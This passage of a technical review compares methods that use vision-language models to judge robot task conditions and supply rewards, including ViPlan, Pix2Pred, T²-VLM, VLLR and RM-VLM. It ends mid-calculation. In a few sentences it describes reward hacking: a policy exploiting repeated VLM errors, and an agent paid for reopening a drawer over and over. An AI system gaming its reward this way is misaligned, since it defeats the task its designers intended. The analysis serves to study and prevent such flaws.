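Better vision explains little of the direct planner's lead in the household tasks. Merler and colleagues replaced the camera image with a blank one for the open model InternVL3.5 38B. As a direct planner, it still completed 24% of the household tasks, the same as with the real image. Apparently it could guess a sensible order of actions from the goal, the text about hidden objects and the record of failed attempts. When the model instead answered questions for the symbolic planner without the image, the planner completed no tasks in either domain.

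### Accuracy and success side by side

Merler and colleagues write that many model families answer at least 90% of the questions correctly. This is true in Blocksworld, but in the household most models score between 50% and 80%. The table shows six models on the hard Blocksworld tasks and the simple household tasks:

| Model | Answers correct, Blocksworld (hard) | Tasks completed | Answers correct, household (simple) | Tasks completed |
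|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 98% | 60% | 52% | 8% |
| InternVL3 78B | 98% | 56% | 71% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 48% | 68% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 36% | 65% | 16% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98% | 8% | 69% | 8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0% | 67% | 8% |

With 25 tasks per level, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the order of the top three models could be due to chance. But the gap between the models that scored 60% and 8% is too large to be chance, even though both answered 98% of their questions correctly.

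The household questions are harder partly because some of them have no clear answer. Even the best models stayed below 90% accuracy on whether an object is next to another, whether something is open, and whether an object is within reach. The simulator has a definite rule for "within reach", but the model is given only the phrase and a picture. Models did better on "holding" and "inside", which leave less to interpretation. Molmo and the AyaVision models also leaned heavily towards answering yes, and DeepSeek-VL2 leaned heavily towards no.

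### How small errors add up

A single episode can require up to 120 correct answers. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the episode, a model with accuracy $p$ gets through with probability $p^{120}$:

| Accuracy per question | Chance that all 120 are correct |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 98% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.0003% |

A model would need an accuracy of about 99.4% to complete half of such episodes. Accuracies of 95% and 99% look similar when a benchmark scores each question on its own, but over 120 questions the 99% model succeeds about 140 times as often.

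The formula doesn't predict the results well. For InternVL3.5 38B on the hard Blocksworld tasks, it gives 9%, but the model completed 60%. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even 98.5% accuracy would give only 16%. One reason is that episodes need at most 120 answers, and many need fewer. The benchmark's setup and the way VLMs make mistakes suggest several other reasons.

Some answers have no effect on the plan. Merler and colleagues had the VLM report which columns are left or right of which others, but the rule for moving a block never uses this. With six blocks and four columns, and leaving out pairs of an object with itself, the opening list has 84 questions:

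- 30 about which block is on which
- 24 about which column a block is in
- 24 about left and right
- 6 about whether a block is the top one in its column

The answers to the last group of questions determine which blocks the agent may move. This group was also the hardest for the models, and some scored close to chance on it. A model that got two of those six questions wrong and everything else right would still score 98% on the list. This may partly explain why two models with the same accuracy completed such different shares of the tasks, since the average gives an irrelevant question about columns the same weight as one where a wrong answer can stop the plan.

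Errors also cluster. Suppose a model answers 120 questions in each of 25 episodes and gets 2% wrong, which makes 60 errors. If the errors were spread evenly, every episode would have two or three. But if ten episodes have six errors each, the other fifteen have none, and the model completes 60% of its tasks with the same accuracy.

ViPlan encourages this clustering because a wrong answer tends to come back several times in an episode that has already failed. Merler and colleagues set the models to give the same output whenever they receive the same input. In one Blocksworld episode, the VLM wrongly answered that the orange block wasn't the top one in its column. The planner therefore ruled out a legal move that it needed, the scene stayed the same, and asking again could only produce the same answer. In a household episode, the VLM mistook an open window for a closed one. The planner told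 the robot to open it, the simulator rejected the action, and the system was liable to keep trying.

Merler and colleagues tried adding the earlier questions and answers to the prompt, with a warning that some of the answers were probably wrong. This hardly helped. The average success rate stayed at 47% in Blocksworld and rose from 4% to 5% in household tasks. Asking the model to reason before answering changed the two rates to 44% and 6%.

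A reward model for the drawer task would ask far fewer questions about each image, but it might ask them at every step, and four questions at each of 30 steps also make 120. One wrong answer does less damage than in ViPlan if the reward is an average, and about as much if the system ends the episode the first time all four answers are yes. The repeated errors are more worrying for reinforcement learning, because a policy can learn to exploit them, which is a form of reward hacking.

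### Letting the model answer "unknown"

A yes/no question forces the model to guess when the image doesn't contain the answer. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) let the VLM answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and count "unknown" as false. Their system, Pix2Pred, also uses a VLM to read conditions from images for a symbolic planner, but it chooses the conditions itself. The VLM proposes candidate conditions, often more than a hundred, from a handful of human demonstrations and labels each one in every image. A search then selects a small set that makes planning efficient.

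This selection addresses a weakness of ViPlan's fixed list. If the VLM proposes both "next to" and "touching", the search favours whichever the VLM labels more accurately, so it tends to discard unreliable questions before the robot depends on them. When Athalye and colleagues kept every candidate condition, the system failed completely. Letting the VLM choose the conditions itself also worked less well than the search.

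Counting "unknown" as false is cautious only if every question is worded so that the task requires the answer "true". The drawer task requires the cup to be inside the drawer and the drawer to be closed. If the system asks "is the cup inside the drawer?" and the image is unclear, "unknown" becomes "false", and the system withholds credit until it has evidence. But if it asks "is the drawer open?" while the robot's arm blocks the view, "unknown" again becomes "false", and the system concludes that the drawer is closed. It should instead ask "is the drawer closed?"

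After the first image, Pix2Pred also gives the VLM the previous images, the labels it assigned to them and the robot's last action. This could solve the problem of the hidden cup. If the previous label was "cup inside drawer" and the last action was to close the drawer, the model can reasonably keep the label even though the cup is out of sight. It can keep a wrong label just as easily, which makes errors at successive steps even less independent. T²-VLM, covered in the next section, tracks conditions over time much more extensively.

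Athalye and colleagues tested Pix2Pred on a Boston Dynamics Spot robot with new objects, rooms and goals, and counted a trial as a success if the system produced a correct plan. It succeeded in all 15 trials of clearing and wiping a table and in 10 of 15 trials of operating a juicer. A VLM that planned directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, succeeded in 11 of the table trials and 5 of the juicer trials. All of Pix2Pred's failures on the real robot, and most of those in simulation, came from wrong labels during the test. The researchers didn't run the system without the "unknown" option or without the previous state, so their results don't show how much either one helps.

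### Five wordings and a second look

Asking again is another way to reduce errors. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a mobile robot that puts each condition to a VLM in five wordings. For a cup on a table, these include "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?" The system takes the majority answer. If all five answers agree, it asks the VLM whether the view is good enough to answer the question. If they disagree or the view is inadequate, the VLM picks a direction such as left, above or closer, the robot moves that way, and the process starts again. After a fixed number of attempts, the system accepts the latest majority.

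On paper the vote helps a lot. If each of the five answers is correct with probability 0.9 and their errors are independent, the majority is correct with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.9^3\,0.1^2+\binom{5}{4}0.9^4\,0.1+0.9^5\approx0.991.$$

Over 120 conditions, the chance of making no mistake would rise from about three in a million to 36%, but this would take 600 queries.

But the five answers come from the same model looking at the same image. Suppose half of the model's errors occur because the cup is behind a box, and no wording changes those answers. The majority can then be right at most 95% of the time, and over 120 conditions the chance of getting every answer right falls back to about 0.2%. Luo's tests give some reason to expect such errors. Altering the images harmed performance far more than rewording the question, and voting over wordings mainly addresses the effect of wording.

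A standard formula, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, estimates how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Five votes with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3, and with a correlation of 0.8 they count as 1.2. Giving each attempt a different strategy for solving the problem was supposed to reduce the correlation, but it didn't improve the results.

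Even different models share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was worth 2.18 independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models were worth 3.51 votes and that changing the model family or prompt style does not eliminate the shared errors. These panels judged text, so the figures don't apply directly to a VLM that answers five versions of a question about a cup. But its errors would probably overlap more than those of nine different models, so five matching answers are weaker evidence than they appear.

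The viewpoint check is the more promising half of the method, because a new image can remove the cause of the error. However, the same VLM judges whether the view is good enough, and it may answer confidently about a cup that isn't clearly visible. The check also needs a robot that can move its camera, whereas a judge that works from recorded video can only choose another frame or another camera.

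In 100 trials on a real robot across four household tasks, Oloo and colleagues' system succeeded 88 times. OK-Robot, which uses a VLM to deal with failures but doesn't look for better views, succeeded 76 times, and COWP, which plans tasks without planning the robot's motion, succeeded 69 times. Something unexpected, such as a dropped object, happened in 72 of the trials, so noticing failures mattered. But the systems differ in several ways, and Oloo and colleagues didn't test the vote separately.

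Oloo and colleagues' simulation experiments bear more directly on splitting. With the camera fixed to the robot's base, they compared questions about conditions ("Is the robot holding the cup?") with two alternatives that asked about whole actions. One asked after each action whether the robot had carried it out successfully, and the other also asked beforehand whether the next action was possible. The questions about conditions led to more completed tasks than either alternative. Oloo and colleagues conclude that VLMs judge observable states more reliably than abstract outcomes. That is plausible, but they measured completed tasks, not the accuracy of the answers. A planner can also do more with "the cup is no longer in the hand" than with "the grasp failed", so the questions about conditions might have led to more completed tasks even if the answers were equally accurate.

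A system can also avoid turning each answer into a firm yes or no. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a VLM's answer as the truth, and keeps the uncertainty in the state that the planner uses. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) converts answers into probabilities and updates them with every observation. It proves that the system will eventually find a working plan if the VLM always gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, by at least a fixed margin. This assumption allows the VLM to be quite unsure but not consistently wrong. The case of the orange block in ViPlan violates it, so more observations of the same scene would only make the system more certain of its mistake. RM-VLM, covered later, similarly keeps probabilities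 for which stage a task has reached.

### One query or one per subgoal

All these systems use the answers while the robot is working. ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee (2025), in *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal*, propose using them afterwards, to report which parts of a task a robot can do. They cite a pancake-flipping robot that completed the whole task in only 17% of its attempts. It picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and failed only when putting the pancake on the plate.

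ElMallah and colleagues' framework, StepEval, gives a VLM the recording and a list of subgoals and asks for a yes or no on each. In the simplest version, one query covers all the subgoals and includes the entire recording. They also mention sending one query per subgoal, possibly with only the relevant frames. They tested neither version. The paper is a proposal for an open-source project and reports no measured accuracy. The 90% accuracy and $5 cost per 100 recordings it mentions are an example of what a report might look like.

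The choice affects both the number of images the model processes and the errors it makes. For the drawer task, one query with ten frames uses ten images, while four separate queries with all ten frames use forty. If each query gets only two or three selected frames, the total is about the same as for the single query, but something has to select the right frames first. In a single query, the model can also use earlier answers when it gives later ones, which could help it rule out that the cup is in the drawer if the robot never picked it up. But it could also carry a mistake about the grasp into every later answer. Separate queries keep earlier mistakes out of the model's input.

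ElMallah and colleagues define the two measurements that a comparison would need: the accuracy for each subgoal and the share of recordings for which every answer is correct. They warn that errors on successive subgoals may be correlated, so the first number doesn't determine the second. With four subgoals and 95% accuracy on each, the share of fully correct recordings could be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors fall in the same recording, to 95%, if they always occur together.

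## T²-VLM: asking once and tracking the answers

Reporting on a hundred recordings requires a few hundred answers from a VLM. Training with a dense reward requires far more, because the agent may take millions of steps and the reward scores each one. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs*, avoid most of these queries. Their system, T²-VLM, queries the VLM only about the first image of each episode. A tracker then follows the objects, and a statistical filter updates the answers.

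### The price of a query at every step

Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, trained a simulated household robot for up to 50 million steps per task. If a VLM needed one second per step, judging 50 million steps one after another would take about 19 months. Running many copies in parallel would take less time but wouldn't reduce the total cost.

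One way out is to have the VLM train a cheaper judge. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) stores images from the agent's attempts and, at intervals, shows the VLM random pairs of them along with the goal. The VLM compares the two images in free text and then picks the one closer to the goal. If it sees no difference, the system discards the pair. These choices train a small network that assigns each image a number $r$, such that the probability of preferring image 1 to image 0 is

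$$P=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}.$$

The network then supplies the reward at every step.

This is still a question about the whole task, phrased as a comparison. In seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and folding a cloth, agents learned better from the comparisons than from scores between 0 and 1 that the VLM gave to single images. But the VLM chose less accurately the closer the two images were in progress, so small advances were hard to reward. In the three tasks with a robot arm, the experimenters made the arm invisible so that the VLM would focus on the object.

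### Questions about the first image

T²-VLM keeps the separate questions. In one of its tasks, a tray holds a red, a green, a blue and a yellow cube, and beside it stand a red bowl and a green bowl. The robot must put each cube into the bowl of its colour and leave the other cubes alone. The VLM describes the image, lists the objects that matter, and writes the subgoals:

- The red cube is inside the red bowl.
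- The green cube is inside the green bowl.
- The blue cube is on the gray tray.
- The yellow cube is on the gray tray.

The VLM then answers yes or no to each subgoal in a separate query. At the start the right answers are no, no, yes and yes, which the system stores as the vector $h_0=(0,0,1,1)$.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as one query per episode, but their counts imply one per subgoal. Over 50 episodes, they report 200 queries for this task, 150 for a task with three subgoals and 100 for one with two. The counts apparently leave out the queries that produce the list of subgoals. The system could reuse that list in later episodes of the same task.

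The VLM also writes two short programs for each subgoal, both of which take the positions of all objects as input. One program generates positions where the cube would satisfy the subgoal, such as points inside the red bowl, and the other generates positions where it would not. During the episode, a video object-tracking model called SAM 2 outlines the objects and provides a box around each one in every frame. The system can then compare the cube's actual position with both sets of generated positions.

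### The filter step by step

A particle filter represents an uncertain quantity by a crowd of guesses, called particles, and favours the guesses that fit the latest observation. Each particle in T²-VLM is a full vector with one number between 0 and 1 per subgoal, where a higher number means more confidence that the subgoal is complete. Zhao and colleagues use 100 particles, and all of them start at $h_0$. Each frame then brings four steps:

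1. **Move.** Every particle continues in the direction it was already going, plus some random noise. Its new value comes from a normal distribution with mean $h_{t-1}+\alpha(h_{t-1}-h_{t-2})$, where $\alpha=0.7$, and a standard deviation of 0.04. (The published formula has a comma in place of the minus sign, but the text describes a constant-velocity model, which requires the difference.)
2. **Measure.** For each subgoal $i$, the system computes $d_i^1$, the distance from the object to the nearest position that satisfies the subgoal, and $d_i^0$, the distance to the nearest position that does not.
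3. **Weight.** Particle $k$ gets the weight
$$\omega_k=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_i^k d_i^0+(1-h_i^k)\,d_i^1\bigr),$$
and the system rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. **Average and resample.** The weighted average of the particles is the new estimate $\hat h_t$. The system then draws a new set of 100 particles, in which those with high weights tend to appear several times and those with low weights tend to disappear.

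### One update for the red cube

Take only the first subgoal and four particles, which after the move stand at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, so the filter is undecided. The robot has just released the red cube over the red bowl. The cube is 1 cm from the nearest satisfying position and 9 cm from the nearest unsatisfying one, so $d^1=1$ and $d^0=9$. Each weight is $9h+(1-h)=1+8h$:

| Particle | Weight | Share of the total |
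|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.37 |

The new estimate is $0.2\times0.13+0.4\times0.21+0.6\times0.29+0.8\times0.37=0.58$.

To resample, the system lays the shares end to end from 0 to 1 and places four evenly spaced pointers on them, with a random offset. If the pointers land at 0.15, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90, they select 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which drops the lowest guess and duplicates the highest.

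The weight formula behaves as Zhao and colleagues say it does, even though it multiplies confidence that the subgoal is complete by the distance to the *incomplete* positions. A cube in the bowl is far from those positions, so confident particles get large weights. If the cube were still on the tray, with $d^1=9$ and $d^0=1$, the same four particles would give an estimate of 0.42. The unit of distance doesn't matter, since rescaling cancels it. The formula fails if both programs generate the same position and the cube sits exactly on it. Both distances are then zero, so every particle gets a weight of zero and the weights can't be rescaled.

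The estimate also changes slowly. If the VLM's first answer is no, all the particles start at 0 and only the noise separates them. Even if the cube is exactly at a satisfying position in the next frame, the estimate rises to only about 0.05, assuming that the system sets negative values to zero. This makes the filter robust to a single misplaced box, but a real change takes several frames to register. Zhao and colleagues tested the filter with 10 to 30 images per reward. Using fewer images reduced tracking time but could lower accuracy, and they considered 25 a good compromise.

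### Paying for a change in the estimate

The agent in these experiments picks from a few ready-made skills, such as "pick up the red cube" or "pull the handle", rather than controlling the arm's joints. After each skill, it gets a reward based on how much the estimated completion has changed. If the estimate for the red cube goes from 0.05 to 0.95, the change is 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues define the reward as a weighted sum of *absolute* differences, which would reward the agent both for putting the cube in the bowl and for taking it out. With signed differences, as in potential-based shaping, taking the cube out would lose the reward gained by putting it in. In their drawer-tidying task, one subgoal is that the drawer is open, and the agent's skills include pulling and pushing the handle. Taken literally, the formula would reward the agent for opening and closing the drawer over and over,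 like the bicycle that collected its bonus by going back and forth. Their agents learned the task anyway, so perhaps the code uses signed differences or episodes ended before such a loop became worthwhile. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper should use signed differences.

### Training and reward accuracy

Zhao and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks. Two are tabletop tasks from CLIPort, in which the agent sorts cubes into bowls or stacks cubes in a given order of colours. The other two use CALVIN, which has a desk with a drawer. In Make-line the agent arranges three cubes in a row, and in Cleanup-desk it opens the drawer and puts two cubes inside. With T²-VLM's rewards, agents achieved about as many subgoals as with rewards computed from the simulator's own record. They achieved more than with RL-VLM-F or VLM-CaR, a 2024 system that turns the checks into code.

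This comparison, which used three training runs per method, may understate how well VLM-CaR and RL-VLM-F perform. VLM-CaR normally tests its code on 100 random attempts to catch checks that pass by mistake, but Zhao and colleagues used only five. RL-VLM-F did poorly in CLIPort and varied a lot between runs in CALVIN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent's ready-made skills make images harder to compare, and that using a learned reward adds instability. Under every method, the agent received exact object positions from the simulator, and only T²-VLM's reward calculation relied on SAM 2.

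They measured reward accuracy separately, as the share of subgoals whose status the system identified correctly in 50 recorded attempts per task, some by an expert and some random. The comparison was with asking the VLM about every subgoal after every decision. With the open model Qwen2-VL-72B, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy, asking every time | Accuracy, T²-VLM | Queries, asking every time | Queries, T²-VLM |
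|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 68.8% | 94.6% | 872 | 200 |
| Stacking cubes | 68.1% | 82.7% | 1,620 | 200 |
| Make-line | 63.6% | 91.0% | 860 | 100 |
| Cleanup-desk | 83.3% | 93.0% | 1,236 | 150 |

The pattern was the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B. Across all three models and four tasks, accuracy ranged from 42% to 86% when the VLM answered every time and from 83% to 95% with T²-VLM. The models date from 2024, and a current VLM would probably be more accurate when answering every time. Accuracy also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives, which affect training differently.

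Making fewer queries doesn't reduce the total time proportionally, because SAM 2 and the filter also take time. With Qwen2-VL-72B on Make-line, 88% fewer queries reduced the total time by less than 1%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the reduction was between 50% and 80%. The episodes here contain only about four to nine decisions each. T²-VLM would save a larger share of the queries in longer episodes, since it makes the same number of queries regardless of episode length.

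On a real robot arm with a camera above the table, Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the rewards and the time taken to compute them, but report no training. Depending on the VLM, accuracy was 93% to 99% for arranging food on a plate and 88% to 92% for setting a table.

### How much the first answers matter

On the sorting task, replacing the VLM's first answers with random ones lowered the filter's accuracy from 94.6% to 81.7%, still above the 68.8% scored when the VLM answered every time. About half of the improvement on this task therefore comes from the VLM's first answers, and the other half from following object positions and comparing them with those expected from the VLM's programs.

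Starting the filter with the correct answers instead of the VLM's made little difference in sorting, but it helped on Make-line because the VLM had trouble with "next to" in the first image. Models in ViPlan also had trouble with this relation. T²-VLM can correct a wrong first answer, but its accuracy is lower in the early frames.

### Recovering from failures

A reward that registers setbacks should teach an agent to deal with them. To test this, Zhao and colleagues caused four kinds of failure during trials: another object occupied the target, the drawer closed at random, the robot failed to pick up a cube, or the tower fell over. They compared the agent trained with T²-VLM with SayCan, which uses a language model to choose skills, and REFLECT, which has a language model analyse the failure and correct the plan. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which each one still completed the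 task within 20 skills:

| Failure | SayCan | REFLECT | Agent trained with T²-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target occupied | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Drawer closed | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Failed pick-up | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Tower fell | 0% | 25% | 100% |

The trained agent needed 9.7 skills on average, compared with a best possible average of 7.5. But it had practised on these tasks for 400 episodes in CLIPort or 2,000 in CALVIN, while the other two systems plan without such practice. The comparison also includes no agent trained on the simulator's own reward. It shows that T²-VLM's rewards are good enough to train an agent that recovers, but not that they work better for this than another accurate reward would.

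### What object positions leave out

The filter can track only conditions that show up in the position of a box, such as "inside", "on top of" and "left of", and often "open", since a drawer's front moves when it opens. It can't track whether a cup is broken, a plate is clean or a stove is on. It can also fail on conditions about position. From a camera directly above the table, a cube held over the bowl can appear in the same place in the image as a cube inside it, so a robot might earn the reward without releasing the cube.

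When a drawer closes on a cup, the tracker loses the cup. The filter, like Pix2Pred, can still carry over its earlier estimate that the cup is inside, whether or not that estimate is right. Zhao and colleagues say a higher $\alpha$ makes the estimate more robust to missing boxes. But Cleanup-desk ends with the drawer open and the cubes in view, so the experiments don't show how long such an estimate would last.

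Subgoals missing from the initial list are harder to recover. The method assumes that the first image shows every object that matters. In a real sorting task, an apple overlapped with a blue bowl, so the VLM took them for one object and produced an incomplete list. When queried again during random exploration, with numbered boxes drawn around the objects, the VLM found the bowl and completed the list. Zhao and colleagues give this one example and no success rate. Querying again can reveal an overlooked object, but it is less likely to help with a requirement that isn't tied to any object's position, such as not spilling the water. If the list omitted such a requirement, that requirement would go unchecked for the whole episode.

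### Turning the checks into code

A designer can also remove the VLM from training altogether. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, did this with VLM-CaR. They showed GPT-4 an image of the start and an image of the goal, and had it infer the task, divide it into subtasks, and write a program to check each one. The programs read the image directly and need no VLM while the agent learns. (*RM-VLM* gets a similar saving by training a small classifier on a VLM's answers.)

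The checks are simple, and a person can read them. In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, one program looks for a yellow shape with more than four corners and counts the key as collected when the shape disappears. Another counts the door as open when its shape changes from roughly a square to a narrower rectangle. Each subtask gives a reward only once per episode, and then the system moves on to the next.

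VLM-CaR then tests the programs on recorded attempts. None of the systems that rely on a VLM's live answers can do this with so little computation. Every check must pass on two expert attempts and on no more than a small, adjustable share of 100 random ones. Otherwise, GPT-4 must revise the program. Most checks failed this test or an earlier one a few times before they passed, and the program for finding an M-shaped block failed 11 times. Random attempts catch checks that pass too easily, but they can't reveal mistakes that only a trained agent would discover. For example, a check that the key has disappeared could also pass if something covers the key.

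With the extra rewards, agents learned faster in the grid worlds and solved one that the same algorithm could not solve with the original sparse reward. Agents also generally did better at pushing and sliding a block with a simulated arm. For three CLIPort tasks, Venuto and colleagues only checked whether the code gave higher rewards to more skilled policies, without training agents. The rewards separated novices from experts in all three tasks, but in two of them experts scored about the same as a policy that took random actions 30% of the time.

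The programs recognise objects by colour and shape, so shadows, overlaps and a robot of the same colour as its target can cause errors. T²-VLM also relies on code written by a VLM, but its code is less fragile because SAM 2 finds the objects and the code only has to process their bounding boxes. However, the designer has to run a tracker on every frame. Neither approach suits a condition that is easy to see but hard to program, such as whether a shirt is neatly folded.

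### Using the VLM only to warm up

Yong and colleagues kept the VLM's live judgement but used it for only the first 200,000 training steps, which is 0.4% of their longest runs and 1% of their shortest. In their system, VLLR, a language model turns the instruction and a structured description of the rooms and objects into an ordered list of subtasks. A VLM, Amazon's Nova Pro, then looks at the current and previous camera images, determines which subtask the robot is working on, and estimates overall progress between 0 and 1.

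During the warm-up, the agent gets a reward whenever estimated progress exceeds its previous maximum, so a single false peak could remove all later rewards. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, perhaps because the VLM mistook another object for the target, no later estimate below 0.9 would earn a reward. VLLR sets an estimate to zero if it is too far above the median of its neighbours. The rewards in this example become 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0. The filter uses later estimates to check earlier ones, so it runs after the robot has collected a batch of experience. It removes isolated peaks, but if the VLM mistook another object for the target for many frames in a row, the false estimates would remain.

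These rewards train only the value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. The robot's policy then learns from the simulator's success signal, plus a small bonus for self-certainty, which is high when the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions. As in EAGER, a wrong estimate therefore can't turn a failure into a success.

Yong and colleagues tested VLLR on CHORES, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated houses. They started from SPOC, a policy trained to imitate shortest paths, and compared their results with FLaRe, which improves SPOC using only the success signal. The success rates were:

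| Task | SPOC | FLaRe | VLLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55.0% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Find and pick up an object | 14.0% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Pick up a visible object | 90.1% | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Visit every room | 40.5% | 60.9% | 68.3% |
| Find an object by comparison ("the largest apple") | – | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| Find an object by its use ("something I can sit on") | – | 79.7% | 90.1% |

VLLR's headline gain of 56 percentage points over SPOC is for finding and picking up an object, where FLaRe already gains 51. VLLR beat FLaRe by 1 to 10 points and generally needed fewer steps. FLaRe appears more efficient at visiting every room, but one of its reported numbers for that task must be wrong. Its efficiency score, which combines success and speed, is 65.7%, and that score can't exceed the success rate, which was 60.9%.

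The VLM accounts for only part of the improvement. Yong and colleagues trained with each addition separately on three tasks:

| Task | Success signal only | With self-certainty | With VLM warm-up | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and pick up an object | 65.2% | 69.2% | 68.0% | 70.7% |
| Find an object | 85.0% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| Find an object by its use | 79.7% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.1% |

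On its own, the warm-up adds 2 to 9 points. With the self-certainty bonus already in place, it adds 0.4 to 1.5 points, which could be noise, since no spread between training runs is reported. The benefit is somewhat clearer in the efficiency scores. For finding and picking up an object, adding the warm-up to self-certainty raises the combined score for success and speed from 60.4% to 63.2%.

Neither VLLR nor T²-VLM tests whether the list of subtasks was necessary. Yong and colleagues could have asked Nova Pro for overall progress without giving it the list, and Zhao and colleagues could have had the VLM write one program for the whole goal. Both methods save mainly by asking less often, which a system with a single question could also do.

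## RM-VLM: questions whose order matters

GeoGrid is a simulated eight-by-eight board with a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. In one task, the agent must visit the red, green and blue triangles in that order. When it stands on the blue triangle, the image looks the same whether or not it visited the other two first, so no question about that image can reveal whether the agent succeeded.

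*RM-VLM*, by Parac, Ardon and colleagues at Imperial College London, uses a VLM to answer questions about single moments and a reward machine to keep track of what has happened so far.

### A machine for three triangles

A reward machine has a finite set of states $U$ and a set of conditions $\mathcal P$. Each state stands for a different degree of completion, as *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) puts it. At every step, a labelling function supplies the set $L$ of conditions that hold. The function $\delta_u(u,L)$ then gives the next state, and $\delta_r(u,u')$ gives the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$. A machine can also have an accepting state $u_A$, which means success, and a rejecting state $u_R$, which means failure. The triangle task needs four states:

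| Current state | Conditions for moving on | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (nothing visited) | on red, on a triangle | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ (red visited) | on green, on a triangle | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ (red and green visited) | on blue, on a triangle | $u_A$ | 1 |

An agent that goes straight to the blue triangle stays in $u_0$ and gets no reward. The policy receives the machine's state along with the image, so it can choose a different direction at each stage without storing earlier images.

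A rule such as "never step on a triangle" becomes a transition to $u_R$ from every state. A machine can count to three with three states, but because its number of states is finite, it can't check an instruction like "put away as many forks as knives" when the number of forks has no limit.

Someone also has to provide the labelling function. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GeoGrid, a programmer wrote this function in nearly all earlier work, using the simulator's internal record. Li, Klassen and colleagues instead trained theirs on recordings with correct labels. RM-VLM needs neither a hand-written function nor labelled recordings, because a VLM provides the labels.

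### From an instruction to a belief

In RM-VLM, a language model reads the descriptions of all the tasks in an environment and writes one shared list of conditions. For each task, it then writes a reward machine that uses those conditions. If parts of the task can happen in any order, it writes a small machine for each part, and a program combines them. The VLM goes through recorded episodes and answers one question per condition, such as "is the drawer open?", each in a separate query. Gemma-4-31B, an open model that handles both text and images, served as both the language model and the VLM.

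If the machine moved on after every yes, a single wrong answer could put it in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief $\tilde u_t$, which assigns a probability to each state of the machine. To update the belief, it uses a transition-emission matrix, which has an entry for every pair of states $u,u'$ and every possible set of answers $\tilde L$:

$$C[u,u',\tilde L]=\sum_{L\subseteq\mathcal P}P(L\mid u)\;\mathbf 1[\delta_u(u,L)=u']\;P(\tilde L\mid L).$$

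The sum runs over everything that might really be true. $P(L\mid u)$ is the prior probability that exactly the conditions in $L$ hold while the machine is in state $u$. The indicator keeps only the cases that would take the machine to $u'$. $P(\tilde L\mid L)$ is the probability that the VLM gives the answers $\tilde L$ when $L$ is the truth. It is a product over the conditions, in which the VLM says yes with its true positive rate if the condition holds and with its false positive rate if it doesn't. Multiplying an entry of the matrix by the old belief in $u$ gives a weight for the move from $u$ to $u'$:

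$$w_t(u,u')=C[u,u',\tilde L_{t-1}]\;\tilde u_{t-1}[u].$$

The new belief in $u'$ is the share of the total weight that belongs to moves ending there:

$$\tilde u_t[u']=\frac{\sum_u w_t(u,u')}{\sum_{u,v}w_t(u,v)}.$$

The prior makes it possible to check each answer against the others. In GeoGrid every object has a colour and a shape, so the agent can't be on something red without also being on a circle or a triangle. Parac and colleagues work through a task that requires only reaching something red, using a VLM with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. If the VLM answers yes to "red" and no to both shapes, 94% of the belief stays on the starting state. If it answers yes to "red" and "circle", 84% of the belief moves to the accepting state.

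### A drawer with two states

Suppose part of a task is to open a drawer. The machine for this part has two states, closed and open, and gives a reward of 1 for opening the drawer and −1 for letting it close again. In RM-VLM's robot experiments, when the drawer was open, the VLM answered yes to "is the drawer open?" 90% of the time. The precision and recall that Parac and colleagues report imply that it also answered yes about 33% of the time when the drawer was closed. The prior in these experiments assumes that a condition has a 0.005 probability of changing at each step if a single action could change it.

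The filter starts out certain that the drawer is closed, and the VLM answers yes. There are two explanations:

- The drawer has just opened and the VLM is right: $0.005\times0.90=0.0045$.
- The drawer is still closed and the VLM is wrong: $0.995\times0.33=0.3284$.

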